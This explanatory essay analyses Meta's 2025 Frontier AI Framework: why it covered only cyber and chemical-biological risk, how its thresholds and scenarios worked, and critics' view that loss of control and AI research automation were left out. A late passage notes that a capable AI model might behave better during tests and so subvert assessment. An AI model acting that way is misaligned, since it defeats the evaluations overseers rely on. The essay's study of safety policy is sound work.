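# Why Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covered only cyber and chemical-biological risk

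## What Meta published in February 2025 and what it committed to

On 3 February 2025 Meta, which develops the Llama family of AI models, published a policy called the Frontier AI Framework. "Frontier AI" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Meta (2025) explained how it would check whether such a model could help cause a catastrophe, and when it would withhold the model or stop building it. The checks covered two "risk domains": cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons.

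Meta's framework covered only cyber and chemical-biological risk. By early 2025, researchers and other AI companies were also discussing AI systems that escape human control, AI that automates AI research, mass persuasion, and help with nuclear weapons. Meta published general criteria for what belonged in the framework but did not explain why it left out each of these domains, so any account of the choice has to combine what Meta wrote with some inference.

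### The Seoul commitments

Meta had promised about eight months earlier to write a policy of this kind. In May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Meta with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists other signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Mistral AI, G42 and Zhipu.ai.

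The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups signatories' duties under three outcomes: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it. Each signatory promised to assess its models across their whole life cycle and to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, that framework had to state the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk "intolerable", and the steps it would take to stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The signatories also agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, due to be held in France in early 2025.

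The commitments did not list risk domains. Each company chose which dangers to write thresholds for and where to set them, and no regulator enforced the promise. In a separate ministerial statement at the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example. One of Meta's two domains therefore matched a danger that ministers had already named, but the ministers were setting work for governments. Meta chose the two domains itself, since the companies' commitments neither required it to cover chemical and biological weapons nor excused it from covering other risks.

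Meta met the deadline with a week to spare. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, credited Meta for this in its piece *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, then turned to what it saw as omissions and ambiguities in Meta's text.

### Which models and which dangers

In the framework's opening section, Meta limited its scope to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, but in the appendix of definitions it wrote only "exceed". The difference matters for a company that is catching up with its rivals, because a model that only equals the best one available is covered by the first wording but not the second. When Meta revised the policy a year later, in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it quoted the narrower wording as the old definition.

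The framework was also limited to catastrophes that could follow directly from developing or releasing a model. Meta described it as part of a wider AI governance programme in which it also assessed other risks. Meta may therefore have considered risks outside the framework, but the framework's thresholds and the promise to stop did not apply to them.

In each of the two domains, Meta listed three catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that it aimed to prevent. For each outcome, it described one or more threat scenarios, which set out how someone might use a model to help bring the outcome about. It also gave examples of enabling capabilities, which a model would need for the scenario to succeed.

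The first cybersecurity entry illustrates the three levels. The outcome is the end-to-end automated compromise of a company-sized computer network that follows best security practice and has all its software up to date. In the scenario, an attacker uses a model to break into such a network, find the sensitive data and steal it or hold it to ransom, either very quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The enabling capability is professional-level skill at "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency against security.

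### The three thresholds

Meta would first test an early version of a model during training. In this round, which it called an "absence validation test", staff would look for the enabling capabilities. If the model was not good enough at them, training would continue. If it was, Meta would run deeper evaluations to find out whether someone could carry out a threat scenario with it. Meta would then use the results to assign the model to one of three levels.

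| Risk threshold | Test | Consequence | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| High | The model provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario in full | Do not release; bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft |
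| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the form of release | Depends on the release strategy |

The table's top two rows correspond to the two parts of the Seoul promise, not to develop and not to deploy. The stop at the critical level was less final than the table suggests. If a model appeared to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and try to reduce the risk to moderate. It would also repeat its threat modelling, in which experts trace the routes to a catastrophe, to check whether any other obstacle stood in the way of one. If they found an obstacle, Meta would add it to the framework as a further scenario and test the model again, and the model could then drop to the high level. Development would stay stopped only if the experts found no other obstacle, and then until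 Meta had adequate safeguards.

This procedure makes sense because each scenario describes one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and a model that gets an attacker past one barrier may leave others in place. For example, a group that can design a weapon may still be unable to make it. But the procedure also allowed Meta to move a model out of the critical category by amending the policy mid-project, and the published text gave no outsiders a role in approving the amendment except the experts Meta chose to consult.

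Meta said it would weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical level. A company leadership team would make the final decision on release, and could approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

### "Uniquely enable" and "uplift"

In the table, "uniquely enabling" describes a model that Meta considered "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model met Meta's test for the critical threshold if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model.

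Read literally, that standard is demanding. Suppose a small group could carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure with Meta's new model but not with textbooks, the internet or any older AI system. The model would uniquely enable the scenario. But if a rival company had already released an equally useful model, the scenario could occur without Meta's model, which would then seem to fall short of the critical threshold even though its abilities were the same. Meta did not discuss this case. The Center for AI Policy complained that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear and that Meta had used the word to narrow its thresholds.

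Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to complete a task, compared with the resources that person already has. Meta proposed to study it by comparing a group that attempts a task with the new model to a control group that attempts the same task with existing resources. In a hypothetical experiment where 20 percent of the control group and 35 percent of the group with the model completed the task, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Meta counted existing AI models among the control group's resources, along with textbooks and the internet, so the baseline rises as those models improve. A new model has to outperform them by a clear margin to show significant uplift.

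The framework contains no figure that would settle whether 15 points would have been "significant". Meta admitted in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough "to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Instead, it would reach a judgement through its internal governance process, drawing on numerous experts, including some from outside the company where appropriate, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. In a second footnote, Meta admitted that it also had no fixed set of numbers for deciding, at an earlier stage of testing, when a model was good enough at the enabling capabilities to need a closer look.

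Other companies faced the same difficulty. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared several companies' safety policies in March 2025 and noted that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. Meta would withhold a model rated high risk and release one rated moderate, but its managers would draw the line between the two case by case. An outsider with the full test results could not have used the 2025 text to work out which rating a model would get.

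### Open weights

Where that line falls matters more for Meta than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Most leading companies keep the weights private and let customers send questions to the model over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

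Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), for example, describes a later model with 816 billion parameters that anyone may download from public sites such as Hugging Face. Two high-end desktop computers can run the whole model at home, and developers can train it further for their own purposes.

A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. With a private model, the company can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a fault for every user at once or switch the service off. Once people have copied the weights to their own machines, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot reach the copies. It also cannot count on the safeguards it built in. Meta acknowledged in the April 2026 version that when it releases weights it has to consider adversaries who change a model's behaviour by continuing its training.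 In the 2025 text, Meta had already listed better ways of monitoring open models after release among the subjects that needed more research.

Meta nonetheless wrote in the 2025 framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It argued that open release lets outsiders examine a model and improves everyone's understanding of the risks. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* discussed the policy alongside chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's aim of making artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, openly available. If Meta rated a model "moderate" and planned to release it openly, it would have to get that rating right the first time.

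### The versions and their dates

Meta has revised and renamed the policy since 2025, and the thresholds set out above are no longer in force.

- 3 February 2025: Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework. Some copies carry the label "Version 1.1", but Meta's own change log lists it as the initial version.
- 7 April 2026: Meta replaces it with version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control as a third domain and makes "substantially contribute" the main test in place of "uniquely enable". The company announces the change the next day in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.
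- 15 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark Open and states that it evaluated the model under a framework with a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

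## Meta's case for starting from outcomes and covering two domains

Meta chose its two domains by working backwards from disasters it wanted to prevent. It traced how someone might cause each one, then asked what a model would have to be able to do to help. Meta called this an "outcomes-led approach" and used it to defend both the framework's structure and its short list of dangers.

### From a disaster to a test

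The procedure starts with a catastrophic outcome. Meta's specialists would hold workshops, with outside experts where Meta thought them relevant, to look for disasters that an advanced model might make possible. For each one, they would map the causal pathways, or chains of events, that lead from access to the model to the disaster. They considered both governments and other groups as possible attackers, and they separated skilled attackers from unskilled ones because an expert may already know what would greatly help a novice.

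Much of a causal pathway usually has nothing to do with AI. An attacker may need money, premises, restricted materials and accomplices, and a model cannot supply all of these. Meta therefore focused each threat scenario on one part it considered essential, then listed the enabling capabilities for that part.

Testing runs in the opposite direction, from capabilities to outcomes. If the absence validation test showed that a model was good enough at all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, Meta would then simulate the scenario. Staff would first give the model the software tools that a particular attacker might add. They might also account for the attacker's budget and any difficulty getting computing power, materials or a laboratory.

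The list of disasters could change. If Meta expected a model to go well beyond the best existing systems, it would run a new threat-modelling exercise in advance to look for dangers not yet on the list.

### Thresholds that start from a capability

Most companies start from capabilities instead of outcomes. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers most often adopt capability thresholds, which describe something a model might be able to do and require extra safeguards once it can. For example, a model crosses Amazon's cyberattack threshold if it enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that use them.

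Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the main developers' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They put Meta's in a separate table because only Meta had based its thresholds on outcomes and scenarios. Meta's approach differs less from the others than the separate table suggests. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, which is close to Meta's first cyber outcome, and Meta's own list includes plain capability levels such as "PhD level proficiency" in a branch of science. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta and OpenAI both belong, says that analysts can start from disasters or from capabilities, and that threat modelling usually works best when they do both.

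The main difference comes after a model passes the capability check. If a new model showed PhD-level proficiency in a relevant field of biology, a company that had set its threshold at that level would have to add safeguards. Meta would instead run another test to see whether a group of would-be attackers could use the model to get through the laboratory work, and would base its restrictions on the result.

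Meta called its levels "risk thresholds", but it described harms without attaching probabilities to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term more strictly, for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A similar threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

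In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies, including Meta, and found none that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. Meta scored highest, at 75 percent, for describing in words the outcomes it would not tolerate.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies decide how much harm they will accept and use that to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. Companies should then rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Meta followed the advice to reason from harms back to capabilities, but it based the final decision on whether a model would enable a scenario, which is harder to measure than a capability.

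### The four criteria

To enter the framework, an outcome had to meet four criteria at once.

| Criterion | What Meta required in 2025 | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and "define one or more simulatable threat scenarios along that pathway" | Dangers that nobody can yet trace step by step or turn into a test |
| Catastrophic | The outcome would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | Serious harms of limited scale |
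| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described", for example at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost, with existing tools and resources | Disasters that the same people can already cause as easily and cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The effects are "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Harms that build up slowly and that people could still put right |

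For Meta to count a disaster as "plausible", there must be a believable route to it, and Meta must be able to simulate part of that route. Meta set these requirements because it wanted a policy that staff could carry out and decisions based on evidence. But a danger can be real before anyone knows how to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum lists four similar features of the risks that suit such policies, but its plausibility criterion is looser. The Forum asks for a credible pathway to extreme harm, adds that a credible risk may still be unlikely, and does not mention simulation.

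In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to this criterion in particular. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI. They accept that a failed search for a causal pathway is some evidence that none exists, but they object that Meta went further and left out every danger for which it could not find a pathway.

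Meta applies the "net new" criterion to the outcome as it described it, including who carries out the attack and how much it costs. An old crime can therefore qualify if AI lets new people commit it or makes it much cheaper. But the criterion can miss gradual change. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little danger to count as net new but the additions accumulate over several releases.

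A harm meets the last criterion if it is either immediate or impossible to fix. The effects of a biological attack might take weeks to appear, but the outcome could still qualify if nobody could stop the disease from spreading.

### The six outcomes

Meta published eight threat scenarios for the six outcomes that passed.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
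| Cyber 1: automated compromise of a well-defended company network | An attacker automates the whole operation, from break-in to theft or ransom, very quickly or for much less than the black-market price | Solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical "zero-day" flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | An attacker automatically finds and uses flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, very quickly or for much less than the black-market price | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real software |
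| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running fraud on a large scale | An attacker automates a whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the black-market price | Carrying out long tasks that require planning and the use of websites and tools |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough scientific and practical ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work; small groups can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | Graduate-level and PhD-level knowledge; explaining science to non-experts; reproducing protocols; interpreting scientific data |
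| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production; such a group improves a medium-impact agent to match a high-impact one | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant field; use of biological design tools |
| CB 3: development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a new agent to a meaningful degree | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant field; use of biological design tools |

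A zero-day flaw is one the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. Meta's example of long-running fraud is "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a victim's trust, often over weeks or months, before taking the money.

Meta's framework arranges its chemical and biological outcomes by who the attackers are and how much damage they could do. The outcomes range from a model helping amateurs make weapons that experts can already make to a model helping experts make new ones. Chemical weapons appear only in the outcome labeled CB 1.

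The wording of a scenario also affects how hard it is for a model to reach the critical threshold. The outcome in CB 3 is a faster programme, so Meta would ask whether the speed-up would have happened without the model. That standard is easier to meet than a requirement that the weapon would not have existed without it.

Not every outcome clearly fits the criteria. Pig butchering is a familiar crime, so Cyber 3 is net new only because the scenario specifies full automation at much less than the black-market price. The scam is also slow by definition, so it qualifies only if the damage is impossible to remedy in practice, perhaps because the money has been moved where it can't be recovered. Meta did not publish its reasons for deciding that this or any other outcome met the criteria.

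### Cyber 1 from start to finish

Cyber 1, the automated break-in at a well-defended company, illustrates the whole procedure. It is easily "plausible" because criminals already break into companies and hold their data to ransom, and testers can build a practice network to simulate the attack. It is net new because the attack would be fully automated and the target follows best practice. It is irremediable in the sense that a company cannot get its secrets back once thieves have copied them.

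The "catastrophic" criterion is harder to meet. The theft of one company's data is a serious crime, but not obviously devastating on a large scale. It could become so if attackers repeated it with little effort against thousands of companies, or if the victim ran something that many people depend on, but the 2025 wording includes neither condition. In April 2026, Meta rewrote the outcome to require that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

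The threat scenario covers every stage of the causal pathway. The attacker enters the network, finds the sensitive data, gains higher access rights, moves from machine to machine and transfers the data out.

Meta would start by testing for the example capability, professional-level skill at capture-the-flag challenges. These suit a first check because a computer can score them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the player either captures the flag or does not. If an early version of the model solved the beginners' challenges but failed the professional ones, Meta would carry on training. If a later version solved the professional ones too, Meta would have to simulate the attack itself.

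Meta did not publish the design of its simulation, but other researchers have built similar exercises. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move between machines to reach a protected internal database and steal data from it. The testers gave each model five independent attempts and scored it on the milestones it reached. A model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

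For a test of Cyber 1, the practice network would also have to be fully up to date and protected by multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The testers would need to know the black-market price of such an attack. Suppose criminals charge $100,000. A model that completes the attack with $5,000 of computing would meet the scenario's condition on cost, but a model would not meet it if it needed $90,000 and took as long as the criminals, even if it completed every step.

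If the model met the conditions and nothing else available could do the same, Meta would treat it as critical. Looking for remaining barriers might then show that ransoms are hard to collect without detection.

Jackson and colleagues used Cyber 1 as their example of a low-probability, high-impact event. They argued that a company that concentrates on such events may overlook how AI is already changing ordinary attacks. In one case they recount, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month, demanding up to $500,000. In a second case, which the AI company Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

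People still directed parts of both operations, so neither matches the "complete end to end automation" of Meta's scenario. Meta could have rated the models involved as high risk if it judged that they gave the attackers significant uplift. But it would have judged this by progress towards fully automating an attack on a very well-defended target, and much of the damage before full automation is possible may come from partly automated attacks on weaker targets.

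### Why Meta preferred outcomes

Meta expected outcomes to stay relevant for longer than capabilities. A threshold tied to a particular skill or exam can go out of date within a few model generations, because every new model passes it or the skill turns out not to matter. A biological attack will be worth preventing whatever the next models can do, so a company that starts from that outcome can replace tests that become too easy without changing its aim. Meta promised only a "somewhat durable" set of thresholds and said it might add or remove outcomes as its understanding improved.

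Meta also argued that a model's capability does not necessarily lead to harm. The knowledge that helps someone make a chemical weapon also helps chemists develop medicines, and a programmer who looks for flaws in software may intend to fix them. If a company restricts a model as soon as it shows such knowledge, chemists and programmers lose a useful tool, even though an attacker might have lacked the materials or practical skill to make the weapon anyway. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk". Jackson and colleagues criticize Cyber 1 but agree that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards and on who is likely to attack.

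This is a good reason to look beyond capabilities, but doing so makes risk harder to assess. A capability test is comparatively easy to run and can give an early warning. Whether a model would enable an attack also depends on the attacker's skill, money and equipment, which testers have to estimate. Meta would probably restrict fewer harmless models than a company that acts on capabilities alone, but it would also be more likely to misjudge a dangerous one.

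Meta's third argument, about priorities, relates most directly to the choice of two domains. Meta wrote that starting from outcomes allowed it to concentrate on "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes", which it identified as cyber and chemical-biological ones, rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks" from capabilities that its technology might not plausibly have. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta added that prioritising these areas would let it "protect national security while promoting innovation".

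There is a sound case for a short list of risks. Each scenario needs specialists to describe it, tests to measure it and sometimes an experiment with human participants, so a company that covers a few risks carefully may achieve more than one that lists dozens and tests none of them well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios, because fully modeling every risk is extremely difficult.

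Meta could also point to its risk modelling as a benefit of its focus. Stelling and colleagues gave it 41 percent in that category, the highest score among the 12 companies, and found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. However, they were grading what companies had written down and did not judge whether Meta's scenarios were good.

The case for a short list still leaves open which risks belong on it. Meta called its two domains the most urgent without publishing a ranking, and Stelling and colleagues found no company that had published probability and severity scores for the risks it modelled. Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons have a long history, known types of attacker and steps that experts can describe and test, so they were likely to do well under criteria that required a traceable pathway and a simulation. Meta's reasoning is a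 stronger case for choosing well-understood dangers than for calling these two the most urgent.

### When one failed step rules out a disaster

Meta reasoned that if a model does not uniquely enable the part of the pathway that a scenario describes, "we know that our model cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome", because the attacker still faces a barrier.

The conclusion follows only if every route to the disaster passes through that part. Suppose an attacker can cause the disaster by completing either steps 1, 2 and 3 (route A) or steps 1 and 4 (route B). If a model cannot help with step 3, route A stays closed, but route B may be open. Only step 1 is essential to the disaster, because both routes require it. Meta described its scenarios as essential parts of "the end-to-end pathway", which does not establish that they are essential to the outcome.

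Collman and colleagues make a similar point about Google DeepMind's policy, in which the company looks for the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. They argue that this set may not exist. In their example, a model might enable someone to develop an engineered pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating work. If any one of these is enough, a model that lacks one of them could still be dangerous.

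In Meta's framework, the problem appears at different points in the two domains. The Cyber 1 scenario covers nearly the whole outcome, so a model that could not enable the scenario could not produce the outcome either. The earlier step, from capabilities to the scenario, is doubtful because Meta would run the full simulation only if a model was good enough at all the enabling capabilities. If one of those capabilities was useful but not essential, a model could lack it, never be tested in the simulation, and still be able to carry out the attack by another method.

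Meta's later changes suggest that this was a practical concern. The only example it gave for Cyber 1 in 2025 was skill at capture-the-flag challenges, but attackers often get into companies by deceiving employees. In April 2026 Meta named personalised phishing on a massive scale among the enabling capabilities for Cyber 1. Phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages, takes different skills from a capture-the-flag challenge. Meta may already have been testing for it in 2025, since it did not publish its full list of enabling capabilities.

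The biological scenarios cover smaller parts of the route to an outcome. One of the two under CB 1 concerns small groups that learn to carry out complex laboratory protocols. If a model cannot teach novices to do this, novices working alone still face a barrier. But the group might recruit someone with laboratory training and use the model for other parts of the plan. Testing would then show that the model does not enable the scenario, even though the outcome remained possible.

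The word "uniquely" creates a further difficulty, because a model can fail to uniquely enable a step in two ways. The step may still be too hard for an attacker who has the model, so the barrier remains. Or the attacker may be able to complete the step without the model, by using a rival's model or hiring an expert, so there is no barrier. Meta's conclusion holds only in the first case. The "net new" criterion gives some protection, since Meta would list an outcome only if nobody could yet bring it about. But Meta applied that criterion to whole outcomes when it wrote the list, and a single step can become easy afterwards.

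Meta's rule against releasing high-risk models reduces the danger, because it would block many models that give only partial help. It would not block a model that helps with a route to harm that Meta had written no scenario for, because Meta also measured uplift against its scenarios.

Other researchers have set out what a developer would need to show before treating a model's failure on a test as proof of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes the premise that the developer's testers are good enough at finding ways to cause harm, compared with users and the AI systems themselves. Goemans and colleagues require developers to justify their choice of attack scenarios, use tasks that represent those scenarios well, and make a thorough effort to draw out everything the model can do. They also list reasons why each requirement might not be met. For example, governments may keep some methods of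 attack secret, and a company eager to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly.

Even moderate doubts about each claim in an argument add up. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work could assign a probability to each claim and carry it through the argument. Suppose those three requirements are independent and a company is 90 percent confident that each one holds. Its confidence that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The remaining 27 percent is the chance that the failed test does not prove what the company takes it to prove, which is different from the chance of a disaster.

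Goemans and colleagues also advise developers to test the easiest routes to harm. A model that cannot help with the easiest attack that would do unacceptable damage is unlikely to help with a harder one. Cyber 1 does the opposite, since its target is a company that follows the best security practice. A model that fails against such a company may still succeed against a hospital or water supplier with old software. Meta could therefore correctly conclude that a model cannot achieve Cyber 1 and still overlook its ability to enable a serious cyberattack.

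A developer can make the argument more reliable by looking for steps that many routes share. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes collecting a "basket" of representative attacks and looking across them for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. The researchers asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. A stage with a high cost in nearly every attack is closer to essential than one taken from a single scenario. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend that companies break their thresholds into parts, monitor the parts together and link each one to several scenarios, so that no scenario has to be perfect from the start.

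Meta dropped the strong conclusion in April 2026. It wrote that its scenarios "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways toward an outcome", and no longer described each one as a single essential part. It admitted in a footnote that it could not claim to have foreseen every threat scenario and that there might be "unknown unknowns". It kept a more cautious form of the argument in its newly added domain, loss of control, saying that "many" pathways have to pass through the failure of the same few control mechanisms.

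## The critics' case that two domains are too few

Critics objected to Meta's choice of dangers as well as its tests. On 6 February 2025, three days after Meta published the framework, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that Meta dealt only with misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help. Experts expected 2025 to be the year of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the Center found it strange that Meta had not considered how agents could lead to a catastrophe.

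Meta had partly accounted for agents. In its first cyber scenario a model runs a whole attack, and in its fraud scenario a model runs a whole scam, but in both a person has chosen the goal. Because Meta's definition of a threat scenario refers to "threat actors", staff who followed it could not write a scenario for a disaster without an attacker. The Center was therefore right about the scope. Meta had confined the framework to misuse through its definitions, before anyone applied the four criteria.

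The Center for AI Policy also praised Meta for considering non-state attackers as well as states, when other companies often considered only geopolitical rivals. Meta had also conceded that some models may be too dangerous to release, which the Center found refreshing from a company that had campaigned so hard for open-source AI. Its larger complaint was that no American law required Meta to keep its promises, and it called for binding, independent safety tests. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

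Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, reacted even faster. In a forum post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, he wrote that the bar for the cyber outcomes seemed very high and that Meta had given no details of its risk assessment. His first point also concerns scope, because setting a high bar within a domain can narrow a policy's coverage, just as leaving out a domain can.

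Other early readers were pleased. One commenter in an online discussion among AI safety researchers had expected a weaker commitment from Meta and thanked the people who had pushed companies to make such promises. This praise is compatible with the criticism, because Meta's promise to withhold dangerous models went further than some people expected but covered only two kinds of danger.

### Testability and importance

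The broader case against Meta's scope concerns the plausibility criterion, which requires a scenario that testers can simulate. Whether testers can simulate a danger depends mostly on how well people understand it, and is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. A company that uses this criterion will therefore drop the least understood dangers first, however large they are.

To simulate an attack, testers need to know roughly what the attacker would do, build a safe stand-in for the target, and decide what counts as success. They may be unable to do any of this for a danger without precedent. The Frontier Model Forum describes the risks from highly autonomous AI as "entirely novel" and says there are no established methods for assessing them.

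Suppose danger A has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, and danger B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million. The expected deaths are 100 for A and 10,000 for B. If testers can simulate A but don't know how to simulate B, Meta's criteria include A and exclude B, even though B's expected deaths are 100 times higher. Nobody could estimate B's probability with much confidence, but B would still be the larger danger unless the estimate was at least 100 times too high.

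Some dangers are serious for the same reason that they are hard to test. Collman and colleagues compare AI companies' policies with risk assessment in more mature fields, where the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself". An aircraft engine, for example, does not change its behavior because it is being inspected. If a capable AI model behaved better during tests, testers would struggle to simulate the danger, and that difficulty would be a reason for more concern.

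The critics argue that the lack of a test for a danger is weak evidence that the danger is small, and so a poor reason to leave it out of a framework. Their argument doesn't require a company to write a threshold for every disaster that someone can imagine. Some filter is necessary, and the Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative".

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, openly gave almost exactly that reason for excluding nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that replicate themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company said that research on how likely these dangers are was immature and often lacked clear threat models or well-developed testing methods. Meta never gave such a reason for any particular domain.

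It is also unclear how much the criterion influenced Meta's choice of domains. Meta asked for scenarios that testers could simulate, which could include scenarios for which nobody had yet built a simulation. OpenAI used very similar criteria, including a requirement that a risk be measurable, and still decided to track AI systems that speed up AI research, a risk Meta left out. Stelling and colleagues remark on this contrast. The criteria alone therefore do not explain Meta's list.

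Meta may have chosen these two domains partly because it already had some experience of testing them. It had built and released CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risks, and METR names Meta among the organisations that have assessed how AI could help someone make biological weapons. This is consistent with the critics' suspicion that Meta listed what it could already measure, but does not prove it. Meta could equally have built those tests because it thought the dangers were the most urgent.

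### What other companies covered

The table below, based on the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows how unusual Meta's list was. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | None |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | None |
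| OpenAI | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic | CBRN | Yes | Autonomous AI research |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | AI research, models that copy themselves |
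| Naver | Biochemical, as an example of misuse | Not named | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | Persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination |
| Cohere | Not named | Malware | Child sexual exploitation, discriminatory or insecure outputs |

Eight of the other 11 companies listed AI research automation, loss of control or something closely related. Google DeepMind's row includes misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Only G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, kept to the same two areas as Meta, and it left out chemical weapons.

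The Frontier Model Forum reported the same pattern in June 2025, four months after Meta published its framework, describing an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member covered at least two of them, so Meta was within the range of its peers, but its own industry body had identified a third domain that Meta left out. The Forum included that domain while admitting that nobody had an established way to assess it, so it evidently did not require an established test before recognising a domain.

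The table does not show exactly what Meta's rivals had written when Meta chose its domains, because some companies revised their policies after February 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation in a later revision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A company can also list a risk without promising much about it. METR lists cyber operations for Anthropic, yet Stelling and colleagues criticise Anthropic for neither prioritising them nor explaining why.

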